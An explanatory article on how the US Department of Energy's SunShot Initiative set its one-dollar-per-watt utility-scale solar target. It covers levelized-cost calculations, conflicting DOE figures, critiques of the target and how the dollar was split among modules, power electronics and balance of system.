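# How the SunShot Initiative set its one-dollar-per-watt solar target and divided it into component targets

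## The SunShot Initiative and how solar costs are stated

The SunShot Initiative was a United States Department of Energy (DOE) effort to cut the price of solar power by about 75 percent between 2010 and 2020, so that it could compete with other electricity without subsidy. Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy, launched it on February 4, 2011. Its central goal was for utility-scale systems, the large ground-mounted plants that sell to the grid at wholesale prices. *The SunShot Initiative*, a short history on the DOE website, gives this goal as about one dollar per watt of capacity, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. DOE staff had already split the dollar into 50 cents for the solar panels, 10 cents for the electronics and 40 cents for everything else.

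The one-dollar goal applies to photovoltaics (PV), panels that turn sunlight directly into electricity. SunShot also covered concentrating solar power (CSP), in which mirrors heat a fluid and the heat drives a turbine. The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *SunShot Vision Study* (2012) lists a separate CSP target of $3.60 per watt for a plant with 14 hours of heat storage. In a 2012 speech, transcribed in *SunShot Summit* (Chu, 2016), Chu said that DOE did not really care which technology won, as long as one did.

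### The parts of a solar plant

Photovoltaic plants generate electricity with modules, which are factory-made panels. To make a silicon module, manufacturers saw purified silicon into wafers, turn the wafers into cells, and seal the cells behind glass, usually in a metal frame. Modules produce direct current (DC), but the grid carries alternating current (AC), so every plant needs power electronics, chiefly an inverter, to convert DC to AC. According to *$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010), a white paper that Department of Energy (DOE) staff wrote for a workshop, a megawatt-scale inverter at the time weighed more than 10,000 pounds and lasted 10 to 15 years. An array of modules could last 30 years or longer, so its owner had to expect to replace the inverter at least once.

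Everything else in the installed price is balance of system (BOS). Some of this is hardware, such as racks, frames and wiring. The rest is soft costs: labor, permits, design, finding customers, overhead and margin. Chu used a house as an example. The brackets that hold the panels are hardware (ideally they do not pierce the roof, because holes add expense), while soft costs include the municipality's fees and procedures and the installers' wages. The list of soft costs varies between documents. The Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) also includes financing and grid integration, which the 2010 white paper does not list separately.

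The Department of Energy white paper estimated the 2010 price of a utility-scale plant with silicon modules at $3.40 per watt. Its line items fall into the categories above as follows.

| Part | Items | 2010 estimate ($/W) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Module | Wafers, cells, assembly, shipping, manufacturers' margins | 1.70 |
| Power electronics | Inverter | 0.22 |
| BOS hardware | Mounting and racking 0.25; wiring 0.14 | 0.39 |
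| Soft costs | Installation labor 0.38; installer overhead and other 0.19; design, management and marketing 0.15; permits 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Remaining BOS | "Other" 0.17; not itemized 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 3.40 |

(The white paper puts BOS at $1.48, but its BOS lines add up to only $1.29, hence the 19 cents in the next-to-last row.)

These parts are not fully independent, because a module's efficiency, the share of incoming sunlight it turns into electricity, affects the price of much of the rest of the plant. Chu used the example of a rise from 16 to 20 percent. The same area of panels then delivers a quarter more power, so any cost that depends on area, such as racks and much of the labor, falls by a fifth per watt. The inverter's cost per watt falls much less, since its size depends on the power passing through it. The Department of Energy white paper even claimed that meaningful BOS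 savings were impossible without more efficient modules.

### Dollars per watt, levelized cost and grid parity

Installed price per watt ($/W) is the price of a complete system divided by its peak output, which is the direct-current power it produces in strong, standardized sunlight. The Department of Energy study states this price in 2010 dollars. The white paper describes, for example, a 20-megawatt plant that covers about 150 acres and takes a crew of 100 people six months to install. This plant would cost its buyer $68 million at $3.40 per watt and $20 million at one dollar per watt.

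Price per watt is easy to compute on the day a plant opens, but it leaves out how much electricity the plant will go on to produce. The same equipment generates more in Phoenix than in New York. Levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) takes this into account by dividing lifetime cost by lifetime output, with both discounted to the present:

LCOE = sum over all years of [cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ sum over all years of [output in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

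Here r is the discount rate, roughly the annual return that investors require. Suppose that one watt of capacity costs $1.00 and generates 2 kilowatt-hours a year for 30 years, and ignore maintenance and taxes. Without discounting, the 60 kilowatt-hours cost 1.7 cents each. At a real discount rate of 7 percent, which the Department of Energy study applies to future costs, they are worth only as much as 24.8 kilowatt-hours delivered today. The LCOE is therefore 4.0 cents per kilowatt-hour, and more than half of that is the cost of financing.

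One dollar per watt has no single equivalent in cents per kilowatt-hour. *The Prospect for $1/Watt Electricity from Solar* (Lushetsky, 2010), a set of workshop slides by the manager of the Department of Energy's (DOE) solar program, gives 4.5 cents. *DOE Pursues SunShot Initiative to Achieve Cost Competitive Solar Energy by 2020* (DOE, 2011), the press release for the launch six months later, gives roughly 6 cents.

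Grid parity is the point at which solar LCOE, without subsidy, equals the price of the electricity that solar would replace, which depends on the buyer. Lushetsky put the average US wholesale price at 5.72 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the average retail price in October 2010 was nearly 10 cents, according to pv magazine's *US to cut installation costs to $1/watt with SunShot initiative* (2011). A system with an LCOE of 8 cents would have passed parity for a household paying the average retail price but been too expensive for the average wholesale market. This is why rooftop systems could have higher cost targets. The Department of Energy study sets targets of $1.00 per watt for utility-scale plants, $1.25 for commercial roofs and $1.50 for homes.

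Solar also reaches parity in some places before others. Lushetsky gave two dates for each market, an "initial" one for the most favorable conditions and a "widespread" one for nearly all conditions. For homes without the federal tax credit, the dates were 2013 and 2015. For utility-scale plants, they were 2014 and 2030, but he assumed a 10 percent tax credit, so these are not dates for parity in the strict, unsubsidized sense. Parity also does not guarantee that people will buy solar. Chu noted in 2012 that electricity cost 25 cents per kilowatt-hour in Hawaii and 33 cents in Puerto Rico, well above what he believed rooftop solar cost there, and he asked why so few people had installed it.

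### Price against cost, and two kinds of watt

A company's cost is what it spends to make something, and its price is what it charges. One of Lushetsky's slides reports that First Solar, the leading maker of thin-film cadmium telluride modules, was aiming in June 2009 for a cost of 52 cents per watt and a price of 63 cents. The Department of Energy's 50-cent module target was a selling price, so it should be compared with First Solar's price, which was 13 cents above it, and not with the cost, which was 2 cents above it. The difference between cost and price was larger for silicon modules. Of the $1.70 per watt that the department's white paper gives for a silicon module in 2010, 62 cents was margin, which manufacturers added at three successive stages of production.

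The terms are also easy to confuse because one company's price is the next company's cost. A developer who buys modules at 50 cents a watt will record 50 cents as a cost, although that sum already includes the manufacturer's profit. DOE also used the terms loosely. The white paper labels the same figures "Installed System Price" in one table and "Component Cost" in another, and the launch release refers to "total costs". However, pv magazine reported at the launch that the one-dollar target covered equipment, labor and a profit margin for the developer, which makes it a price.

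The price per watt also depends on which watts are counted. A plant has a DC rating, the combined peak output of its modules, and an AC rating, the most its inverters can deliver to the grid. Developers often install more module capacity than inverter capacity because modules seldom run at their peak. Suppose a developer pays $130 million for a plant with 130 megawatts of modules and 100 megawatts of inverters. The plant costs $1.00 per DC watt and $1.30 per AC watt. Anyone who compares the AC figure with a DC target of $1.00 will conclude that the plant missed the target by 30 percent, when it met it exactly. The Department of Energy study uses DC watts for photovoltaics and AC watts for CSP, so its $1.00 and $3.60 figures would not be directly comparable even if the CSP figure did not include heat storage.

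### From the 2010 workshop to the 2017 announcement

Before anyone proposed the one-dollar target, DOE's Solar Energy Technologies Program was aiming for $2.20 per watt at utility scale by 2016. Prices had been falling quickly, from $8 per watt in 2004 to an expected $3.50 or less in bids by the end of 2010. The Department of Energy white paper gives $2.20 as both the program's "current goal" and the price the industry would probably reach if DOE launched nothing new. On the same trend, it projected $2.50 for commercial systems and $3.50 for home systems.

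The proposal for a steeper cost reduction went to a workshop in Washington on August 10 and 11, 2010, as a white paper titled "$1/W Systems: A Grand Challenge for Electricity from Solar". The paper bore the names of DOE's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which housed the solar program, and its Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky, early-stage energy technology. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the paper was material for discussion and did not represent existing, planned or proposed policy. Its deadline was 2017, earlier than SunShot's better-known one. By then, all key components and installation methods were to be demonstrated in systems of at least 5 megawatts, and the first orders were to be placed for equipment that could deliver one dollar per watt.

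When Chu presented SunShot in February 2011, the deadline had become the end of the decade. The Department of Energy (DOE) promised in its release to cut the price by about 75 percent, which fits a starting price of $4.00 per watt, the 2010 benchmark that the Vision Study later used. (From the white paper's $3.40, the cut would be 71 percent.) For actual prices at the time, pv magazine cited estimates from the market analysts GTM Research of $3.50 to more than $7 per watt for plants built for utilities, depending on their size and on whether the panels stood on the ground or on commercial roofs. The magazine also described SunShot as more of a strategy than a program with its own budget. The $27 million that DOE announced with it went to nine projects, four of them under an existing incubator scheme for young solar companies.

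The release described SunShot as building on President Kennedy's 1960s "moon shot" goal of landing a man on the moon. Chu returned to the comparison in 2012, when he quoted Kennedy's September 1962 speech and argued that climate change made the present stakes at least as high, though the country faced no comparable military threat.

SunShot drew on the two parts of DOE behind the white paper and on the Office of Science, which funds basic research. Ramamoorthy Ramesh directed SunShot. A DOE organization chart shows separate groups under his management team for module and other converter technology, for power electronics, and for balance of system.

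The Vision Study followed in February 2012, a year after the targets were set. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a DOE laboratory, coordinated the project and carried out the analysis. The study assumed that the industry would reach the targets by 2020 and calculated how much solar power the country would build as a result. Ramesh wrote in the preface that the study explored how far solar could go under a specific set of assumptions and did not predict that solar would beat its competitors. The study is therefore poor evidence that anyone had shown the one-dollar-per-watt target to be achievable before choosing it.

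On September 12, 2017, DOE announced that the solar industry had met the utility-scale goal three years early. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) gives the result as an average of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with no figure in dollars per watt. It mainly credits the fall in module prices and calls the soft costs "stubborn". Rooftop systems had not yet reached their 2020 targets. The same day, DOE's solar office put residential solar at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a target of 10, and commercial solar at 11, against a target of 8.

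## How DOE got from electricity prices to one dollar per watt

DOE justified the target by working back from the price of electricity to the price of a plant. It argued that solar power would spread without subsidy once it cost no more than wholesale electricity, which was about 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A plant with an installed price of one dollar per watt would generate electricity at about that cost, so DOE should aim for that price. DOE's August 2010 white paper made most of this argument in one sentence, which said that such a plant could compete with wholesale power "nearly everywhere in the US".

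SunShot's director, Ramesh, told physicists in a talk that the "first premise" was doing without subsidies, according to Scientific American's *Can the U.S. Jump Back into the Solar Race?*. Solar power therefore had to beat US wholesale electricity prices, which was difficult. The white paper compares these prices with those in Japan, Germany and Italy, because the industry was concentrating on countries with expensive electricity and high subsidies. Manufacturers could raise their profits there through small improvements to existing products. DOE staff concluded that private investors were unlikely to fund the much larger advances that an unsubsidized American plant would need.

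DOE officials disagreed about what the 5 to 6 cents represented. Lushetsky's figure of 5.72 cents was the national average wholesale price. In pv magazine's *SunShot director talks technology, funding and Chinese competition* (2011), Ramesh described 5 cents as the lowest wholesale rate and put the average value of electricity at around 12 cents. That 12 cents can't be a wholesale average, since it is higher than even the average retail price at the time. Solar at 5 cents would match or beat every competitor on the wholesale market if Ramesh was right, but if Lushetsky was right, solar at 5.72 cents would still be too expensive wherever wholesale power cost less than average.

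### The levelized cost of a one-dollar plant

The formula for levelized cost becomes simpler if the owner pays the whole price at the start and the plant produces the same amount every year:

LCOE = (installed price × CRF + yearly operating cost) ÷ yearly output

CRF = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

CRF, the capital recovery factor, is the fraction of the initial price that a plant must earn each year, for n years, to repay its investors with an annual return of r.

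Lushetsky set r to the weighted average cost of capital, which averages the interest on a plant's loans and the return its shareholders expect. He used 8.2 percent for favorable financing and 9.9 percent for unfavorable financing. At 8.2 percent over 30 years, the capital recovery factor is 0.0905, so a plant that costs one dollar per watt, or $1,000 per kilowatt, has to earn $90.51 per kilowatt each year. At 9.9 percent, it has to earn $105.20.

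Yearly output depends on the capacity factor, the plant's average output as a share of its peak. The Department of Energy's Vision Study uses a capacity factor of about 23 percent for utility-scale photovoltaic plants, or 2,015 kilowatt-hours a year from each kilowatt. Dividing $90.51 by 2,015 gives 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The white paper uses a capacity factor of 28 percent for plants built in 2016, which lowers the cost by almost a fifth.

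| Capacity factor | Yearly output per kW | LCOE at 8.2% | LCOE at 9.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 2,015 kWh | 4.5 cents | 5.2 cents |
| 28% | 2,453 kWh | 3.7 cents | 4.3 cents |

These figures leave out taxes, operating costs and the gradual loss of output as modules age. The Vision Study has the numbers needed to add them. According to its financial chapter, published by the Department of Energy, lenders supply 60 percent of the money for a utility-scale plant at about 7 percent interest, and shareholders supply 40 percent and expect 15 percent. Interest is tax-deductible, and federal and state income taxes together take about 38 percent, so the average cost of capital is

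0.60 × 7% × (1 − 0.38) + 0.40 × 15% = 8.6%

This rate is nominal, meaning it includes inflation. With inflation at 3 percent, the study's real rate is 5.5 percent. Lushetsky's 8.2 and 9.9 percent are probably nominal too, since 8.6 falls between them.

At 5.5 percent over 30 years, each kilowatt has to earn $68.81 a year, or 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at a capacity factor of 23 percent. The usual way to account for taxes is to multiply the capital recovery factor by a project finance factor, as described in *Financial cases & methods*, part of the Annual Technology Baseline, a set of cost assumptions for US power plants. Without tax credits, this factor is (1 − T × D) ÷ (1 − T), where T is the tax rate and D is the present value of the depreciation the owner can deduct per dollar invested. Under the five-year depreciation schedule for solar plants, D is about 0.80 and the factor is 1.12,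 which raises the capital cost to 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The remaining assumptions come from the photovoltaics chapter of the Department of Energy study. Operation and maintenance at $6.50 per kilowatt per year add 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new inverter after 20 years, at 10 cents per watt, adds another 0.1 cents. If the modules lose 1 percent of their output each year, the cost per kilowatt-hour rises by 11 percent, to a total of 4.7 cents.

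The full calculation ends only slightly above the 4.5 cents of the simple one, mostly by luck. The simple version leaves out several costs, but it also uses a nominal rate, which makes capital look too expensive in constant dollars, and the two errors largely offset each other. The choice between real and nominal matters more than any of the additions. A real LCOE of 4.7 cents means a price that starts near that level and rises with inflation for 30 years. If the plant's owner sold power at a fixed price instead, it would have to be about 6.4 cents.

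### Four figures for the same dollar

DOE's own documents disagree about the cost of electricity from a one-dollar plant, and the white paper even disagrees with itself.

| Source | LCOE at $1/W | Stated conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Energy white paper, table | 3.8 cents | Includes 0.3 cents for operation; capacity factor of 28% in the 2016 column |
| Lushetsky | 4.5 cents | Optimal sunlight |
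| Department of Energy white paper, text | 5 to 6 cents | Nearly everywhere in the US |
| DOE press release at the launch | About 6 cents | None |

Later statements stayed at the upper end. Ramesh gave 5 to 6 cents in his 2011 interview, and *The DOE SunShot Initiative*, the abstract of a talk to the American Physical Society, gives roughly 6.

DOE did not publish its calculations with these numbers, and Lushetsky referred readers to a list of assumptions that was still in preparation. Different assumptions about a plant's yearly output could explain most of the disagreement between them. At a capacity factor of 28 percent, the full calculation above gives 3.9 cents, close to the 3.8 in the white paper's table. At 23 percent, it gives 4.7 cents, close to Lushetsky's 4.5.

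The higher figures fit plants on fixed mounts in ordinary locations. *Technology advances needed for photovoltaics to achieve widespread grid price parity* (Jones-Albertus, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models the output of the same fixed plant in several places. Each kilowatt produced 1,880 kilowatt-hours a year in Daggett, in the California desert, 1,480 in Kansas City and 1,120 in Seattle. With these outputs, the full calculation gives 5.1 cents in Daggett, 6.5 in Kansas City and 8.5 in Seattle. DOE's "5 to 6 cents" would then describe a plant with an output between those of Daggett and Kansas City.

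Jones-Albertus and colleagues, who worked at DOE and NREL, also listed the original assumptions behind the 5 to 6 cents: an 8.6 percent discount rate, a 30-year life and a 1 percent loss of output each year. These match the Vision Study's assumptions, which makes the explanation more plausible, although it is still a reconstruction. Mixing real and nominal figures could also account for part of the difference, because the white paper's table does not specify which it uses.

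The 3.8-cent figure is the hardest to defend. A fixed plant in Daggett has a capacity factor of only 21 percent. Mounts that follow the sun would raise this to about 26 percent, if they helped as much there as Jones-Albertus and colleagues calculated for Kansas City. DOE staff may have reached 28 percent by dividing output by the plant's smaller AC rating. If so, they should not have combined that percentage with a price per DC watt, and the true cost would be higher than 3.8 cents.

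### Why exactly one dollar

Running the same calculation in reverse gives the highest price at which a plant breaks even for a given electricity price. At Lushetsky's average wholesale price of 5.72 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even price is $1.14 per watt for a fixed plant in Daggett, 87 cents in Kansas City and 63 cents in Seattle. For a plant with a 23 percent capacity factor, it is $1.23. One dollar is a reasonable choice within this range, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer it to 90 cents or $1.10.

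The white paper also reads as if the one-dollar target had been chosen before most of the analysis was done. It presents the component prices as what a one-dollar system would require. It compares a reference case with a one-dollar case, but does not test whether, say, $1.25 per watt would have achieved most of the same result.

Minh Le, who later ran DOE's solar office, told VX News that Chu had challenged the department to work out what it would take for solar to be widely deployed. Ramesh told pv magazine that DOE aimed for the lowest wholesale rate because it had decided to shoot for the sun and "might as well shoot for the best target".

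DOE seems to have derived the one-dollar target from what electricity buyers would pay, rather than by extrapolating from what solar companies were already achieving. Le, who had come to DOE from Evergreen Solar, a Massachusetts panel manufacturer, recalled in Merchant's *Can a new SunShot push the US toward 100% clean energy?* that the target shocked him because in the United States the module alone already cost more than DOE wanted to pay for a complete plant. He said companies responded that DOE was crazy. Their disbelief supports this account of the target's origin, but it doesn't show that the target was wrong.

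DOE later treated the target of one dollar per watt as less fixed than the target in cents per kilowatt-hour. By 2015, according to Jones-Albertus and colleagues, the utility-scale target was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in a place with moderate sun, such as Kansas City. A plant with fixed panels could meet it at $1.10 per watt in 2015 dollars. They attributed the extra 10 cents per watt to cheaper financing and more demanding assumptions about reliability, with modules losing only 0.2 percent of their output a year. They also acknowledged a small increase in the price that counted as grid parity.

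### Fixed mounts, tracking and the 75 percent

A fixed mount holds its modules at one angle. A one-axis tracker turns them from east to west during the day, which costs more but produces more electricity. For Kansas City, Jones-Albertus and colleagues put the added price at 10 cents per watt and the added output at 21 percent. Under their assumptions for 2020, electricity costs 5.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from a tracking plant priced at $1.20 per watt and 5.7 cents from a fixed plant priced at $1.10. A target in dollars per watt therefore favors fixed mounts, even where tracking makes electricity cheaper.

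The official one-dollar target was for fixed-mount systems. According to a footnote in the Department of Energy study, tracking systems could cost slightly more and still reach a comparable LCOE. NREL's analysts nevertheless used the one-dollar price for tracking plants, because their planning model represented every utility-scale photovoltaic plant as a one-axis tracking system. The footnote adds that this modeling choice did not imply that trackers would dominate every market.

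The substitution favors solar. If tracking raises output by 21 percent, a tracking plant at one dollar per watt competes about as well as a fixed plant at 83 cents. The study's projections of how much solar the country would build therefore assume cheaper solar electricity than the official target would have delivered.

The promised cut of "about 75 percent" has a similar weakness, because it depends on which 2010 price one starts from.

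| 2010 price | What it describes | Cut needed to reach $1.00 | Price after a 75% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.40 | White paper's estimate for silicon modules | 71% | $0.85 |
| $3.80 | Vision Study's average for late 2010 | 74% | $0.95 |
| $4.00 | Vision Study's benchmark | 75% | $1.00 |

The $3.40 and $4.00 estimates differ mainly in the cost of the module and the balance of system. The Vision Study puts each at about $2.00 per watt, well above the white paper's figures. It also gives about $3.00 per watt for the cheapest plants of late 2010, and reaching one dollar from there would have required a cut of only 67 percent.

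The Vision Study assumed one-axis tracking when it calculated the LCOE of its $4.00 plant, so going from that plant to a fixed one at $1.00 is partly a change to a simpler product. Module prices were also falling. By the first half of 2011, within months of the launch, they were heading toward $1.50, a quarter below the benchmark. The absolute price is therefore a better test of whether the industry succeeded than the percentage reduction.

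### Sunlight, finance and gas

DOE's phrase "nearly everywhere" is hard to reconcile with regional differences in sunlight. Even with the easier assumptions of 2016, Jones-Albertus and colleagues found that a fixed plant at $1.10 per watt would generate electricity for 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Daggett and 7.4 cents in Seattle. Seattle is an extreme case, with the lowest solar output they knew of in the contiguous states. New York is more typical of the places where many people live. In the DOE study, a plant at $4.00 per watt without the federal tax credit produced electricity for 18 to 24 cents across Phoenix and New York. Dividing by four to approximate a $1.00 plant gives 4.5 to 6 cents, even with trackers.

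Financing terms can affect the cost of solar electricity as much as hardware prices do, because almost all of a plant's cost comes at the beginning and its owner pays financing costs for decades. Going from Lushetsky's favorable rate to his unfavorable one raises the LCOE by 16 percent, the same effect as adding 16 cents to the price per watt. The repayment period has an even larger effect. The planning model in the appendix to the Department of Energy study evaluates costs over a 20-year financial lifetime, although its plants last 30 years. At a real rate of 5.5 percent, repayment over 20 years instead of 30 raises the yearly capital charge by 22 percent.

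Financing terms for solar later improved. Jones-Albertus and colleagues used a nominal rate of 7.0 percent in place of the original 8.6. With their lower inflation assumption, the real rate falls from 5.5 to 4.4 percent, and a plant could cost about 13 percent more without increasing the capital cost per kilowatt-hour. That alone would be enough to justify the change from $1.00 to $1.10. Better lending conditions can therefore bring solar closer to grid parity without any advance in the technology, and higher interest rates can reverse that gain.

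Wholesale prices were no more stable. Gas-fired plants often set the price of electricity, and DOE assumed in its study that natural gas would cost about 50 percent more by 2030 and 95 percent more by 2050. Instead, gas became cheaper in the United States during the 2010s. If the wholesale price fell from 5.72 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even price for a fixed plant would drop from $1.14 to 76 cents per watt in Daggett and from 87 to 58 cents in Kansas City. A plant that met DOE's target would then lose money in both places.

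However, solar could compete in some markets without the full price cut. California used a benchmark called the Market Price Referent to judge what renewable electricity was worth. The photovoltaics chapter of the Vision Study projects that utility-scale solar would compete with this benchmark by 2015, at costs above the SunShot target.

### Solar power's falling value

A more fundamental objection is that solar changes the price it has to match. A comparison with the average wholesale price treats a kilowatt-hour as equally valuable at any time of day. But solar plants in a region all produce around midday, and they burn no fuel, so the first ones replace the most expensive generators then running, and later ones replace cheaper generators. Midday electricity therefore loses value as solar is added, and a new solar plant earns less than the one before it, even if both cost the same to build.

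DOE's analysts knew about this problem. In the early years of their scenario, solar output coincides with high midday demand and saves expensive gas. By the time solar supplies 14 percent of electricity, net load, which is demand minus solar and wind output, peaks in the evening instead. The DOE study addresses it with flexible power plants, customers who agree to reduce demand, and concentrating solar plants that store heat. Its scenario still has photovoltaics supplying 19 percent of electricity in 2050, with the price unchanged at one dollar per watt.

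In 2016, Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and Shayle Kann of the energy research company Greentech Media argued for a target much lower than one dollar per watt in *Why Solar Will Need to Cost 25¢ Per Watt by 2050*. The council had already published the core of the argument in *World needs post silicon solar technologies*, which calls a target of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour "deceptive" because the value of one more panel depends on what is already on the grid. Sivaram and Kann cited research suggesting that solar would lose roughly 70 percent of its value by the time it supplied 30 percent of electricity. They concluded that if one dollar per watt was competitive when solar was rare, 25 cents would be necessary by 2050.

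The 25-cent figure is also rounded. A 70 percent loss from one dollar would leave 30 cents, while 25 cents corresponds to a 75 percent loss. The figure also has the same weakness as DOE's premise, because it is based on the assumption that one dollar per watt is competitive at low solar shares. Where the break-even price is 87 cents, a 70 percent loss would leave 26 cents.

Sivaram and Kann considered two remedies for solar's loss of value and found both insufficient. They cited a study of California's grid which found that if storage costs in 2030 were 80 percent below existing projections, the loss at a 30 percent renewable share would be about a third smaller. In the same study, customers who responded strongly to hourly prices prevented only 15 percent of the loss. If the same reductions applied to Sivaram and Kann's own estimate of a 70 percent loss, cheaper storage would raise the required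 price to about 53 cents per watt, and flexible demand alone would raise it to about 40 cents. These are rough figures because they apply results from one state to the world, but both are well below one dollar.

Greentech Media's *Making solar too cheap to meter*, a direct reply, disputes the assumption that the pattern of electricity demand will stay roughly the same. It argues that cheap midday power would attract factories and water-pumping stations, and that regulators would introduce prices that vary by time of day. People could heat water or cool buildings while the sun was shining. Electric vehicles would add both demand and a lot of storage. The reply estimates that meeting California's goal of 1.5 million electric vehicles would provide over 135 gigawatts and 450 gigawatt-hours of batteries, in a state whose peak demand is below 50 gigawatts.

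That estimate is much too optimistic. It implies 300 kilowatt-hours per vehicle, several times the capacity of an ordinary electric car's battery, and 90 kilowatts of power, far more than a home charger can deliver. The general point still holds, because a study that applies new prices to today's customers cannot capture uses of electricity that do not yet exist. How much those uses will offset the loss remains to be measured, and the reply gives no estimate. The reply also supports cheaper solar as a goal, and calls only for research and policy to work on demand at the same time.

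For the 2020 target, the objection had limited force nationally. *The cost of solar energy production has plunged* (Physics Today, 2021) reports that solar provided only 2.3 percent of US electricity in 2020, although California, with a much larger share, already had midday surpluses. The objection matters far more for DOE's longer-term aims. The same article reports DOE's estimate that solar would have to supply 30 to 50 percent of the country's power in a carbon-free system, a range that includes the share for which Sivaram and Kann proposed 25 cents.

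DOE moved toward their number without adopting it. In 2021 it set a 2030 target of $20 per megawatt-hour, or 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, without tax credits. Greentech Media equates 25 cents per watt with about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Looking back at SunShot that year, Le told Merchant that solar had already shown it could compete on price, and that the next phase was about integrating it into the grid.

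## How the dollar was divided among modules, power electronics and the rest

An August 2010 Department of Energy (DOE) white paper divides the dollar into 50 cents for modules, 10 cents for power electronics and 40 cents for the rest. It attributes these targets to "preliminary DOE analysis on required component costs" and compares them with its estimate of 2010 prices and its $2.20 projection for 2016.

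| Part ($/W) | 2010 estimate | 2016 projection | Target | Cut from 2010 | Cut from 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 1.70 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 71% | 52% |
| Power electronics | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 55% | 44% |
| BOS | 1.48 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 73% | 59% |
| Total | 3.40 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 71% | 55% |

To reach its targets from 2010 prices, SunShot needed cuts of $1.20 per watt for modules, $1.08 for balance of system (BOS), which includes racks, wiring and labor, and 12 cents for power electronics. Modules made up half of the total. DOE expected the industry to achieve much of this reduction by 2016 without the program. That would leave SunShot to cut slightly more from BOS (57 cents) than from modules (55 cents), along with 8 cents from power electronics.

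### The other set of targets in the appendices

The white paper's appendices use different numbers. In an appendix on ways to reduce costs, DOE staff wrote that BOS had to fall to about 44 cents per watt and the inverter to about 8 cents, though the table they cited gives 40 and 10. The next appendix starts from a module price of 48 cents. These three figures add up to one dollar.

DOE staff did not explain where these numbers came from, but simple arithmetic on the Department of Energy tables reproduces them. Each is the part's price in the 2016 projection divided by 2.20, the factor that reduces a $2.20 plant to one dollar:

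Module: 1.05 ÷ 2.20 = 0.477

Power electronics: 0.18 ÷ 2.20 = 0.082

BOS: 0.97 ÷ 2.20 = 0.441

The white paper describes this proportional method only for costs inside the module, where DOE staff divided the 48 cents among capital, materials and labor in the proportions they projected for a typical silicon module in 2016. They gave no method for BOS, but its three lines follow the same rule. Dividing the projected 38, 41 and 18 cents by 2.20 and rounding to the nearest cent gives the 17, 19 and 8 in the table. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

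The official targets of 50, 10 and 40 cents are probably the same numbers rounded to the nearest ten cents. Scaling the 2010 prices would give 50, 6.5 and 43.5 cents, which round to the same targets, so the official targets alone aren't enough to determine which year's prices DOE staff started from. The rounding matters more for the smaller parts, giving power electronics about a fifth more than its proportional share and BOS almost a tenth less. DOE staff may have had a reason to set a harder target for BOS, but the white paper doesn't give one. They also mixed the two sets of numbers in the appendix, where targets of 8 cents for power electronics and 44 cents for BOS appear with the 50-cent module target, for a total of $1.02.

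### What a proportional split leaves out

A proportional split requires every part of the plant, including glass, inverters and building permits, to become cheaper by the same factor. It gives very little information about how cheap each part could become. Engineers working from the bottom up would estimate how low each price could go by the deadline and how much research that would take, then assign the largest cuts where they were easiest. For example, if an extra 10 cents were easier to save on installation than on modules, 60 cents for modules and 30 cents for BOS would be a better division of the same dollar.

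In its 2016 projection, DOE expected module prices to fall by 38 percent from 2010, balance-of-system (BOS) prices by 34 percent and power electronics prices by 18 percent. Scaling the projection down to one dollar per watt therefore gives power electronics a larger share than scaling down the 2010 prices would, but the difference is less than 2 cents per watt.

RMI, an energy research organization, produced an independent estimate from a design workshop on BOS that it held in June 2010, two months before DOE's workshop. Newman and Maurer (2010), in *Achieving Low-Cost Solar PV*, reported that the workshop's ideas could reduce BOS costs to between 60 and 90 cents per watt, 45 to 65 percent below the best practice at the time. Their estimate covered everything except the module, so the comparable DOE target is the 50 cents for BOS and power electronics together, which is 10 cents below the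 low end of their range. With their estimate, a one-dollar plant would have needed a module priced at 10 to 40 cents per watt.

This shows that a BOS figure that looked achievable, plus DOE's own 50-cent module, would have come to more than a dollar. It doesn't show that 50 cents for everything else was impossible, because Newman and Maurer were looking for near-term savings, while DOE had several more years and was counting on much more efficient modules. DOE consulted the industry on BOS later. According to RMI's *DOE's Audacious Goal*, RMI helped run a DOE workshop on BOS in Washington in February 2011, half a year after DOE staff had published the 40-cent figure.

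DOE also kept the same targets when its estimate of the starting point changed. The Department of Energy Vision Study put the 2010 benchmarks at $2.00 each for the module and BOS, and 20 to 30 cents for the inverter. Dividing the dollar in proportion to those figures would give the module and BOS about 47 cents each, but the study kept their targets at 50 and 40 cents. BOS therefore had to fall by 80 percent, up from 73 percent in the white paper, and the module by 75 percent, up from 71 percent.

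Dividing the dollar this way is still defensible. In 2010 nobody knew which part would become cheap first, and equal percentage cuts at least required every part to get cheaper. An error in the split also matters little if a part that beats its target can make up for one that misses. But the component targets are then only a provisional budget. A plant with a 30-cent module and 60 cents of BOS would have met DOE's goal, even though its BOS was 50 percent over target.

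### Inside the module and the balance of system

Department of Energy staff divided the targets further. The figures below come from the department's appendix with the 48-cent module. The last column converts each target into dollars per square meter of module, assuming that modules turn 29 percent of sunlight into electricity.

| Item ($/W) | 2010 | 2016 | Target | Target per m² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
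| Module: capital | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | $27 |
| Module: materials | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.22 | $65 |
| Module: labor | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.05 | $16 |
| Module: margin | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.11 | not given |
| BOS: mounting, wiring, other | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.17 | $50 |
| BOS: installation labor, overhead, other | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.19 | $54 |
| BOS: permitting, design, management | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.08 | $24 |

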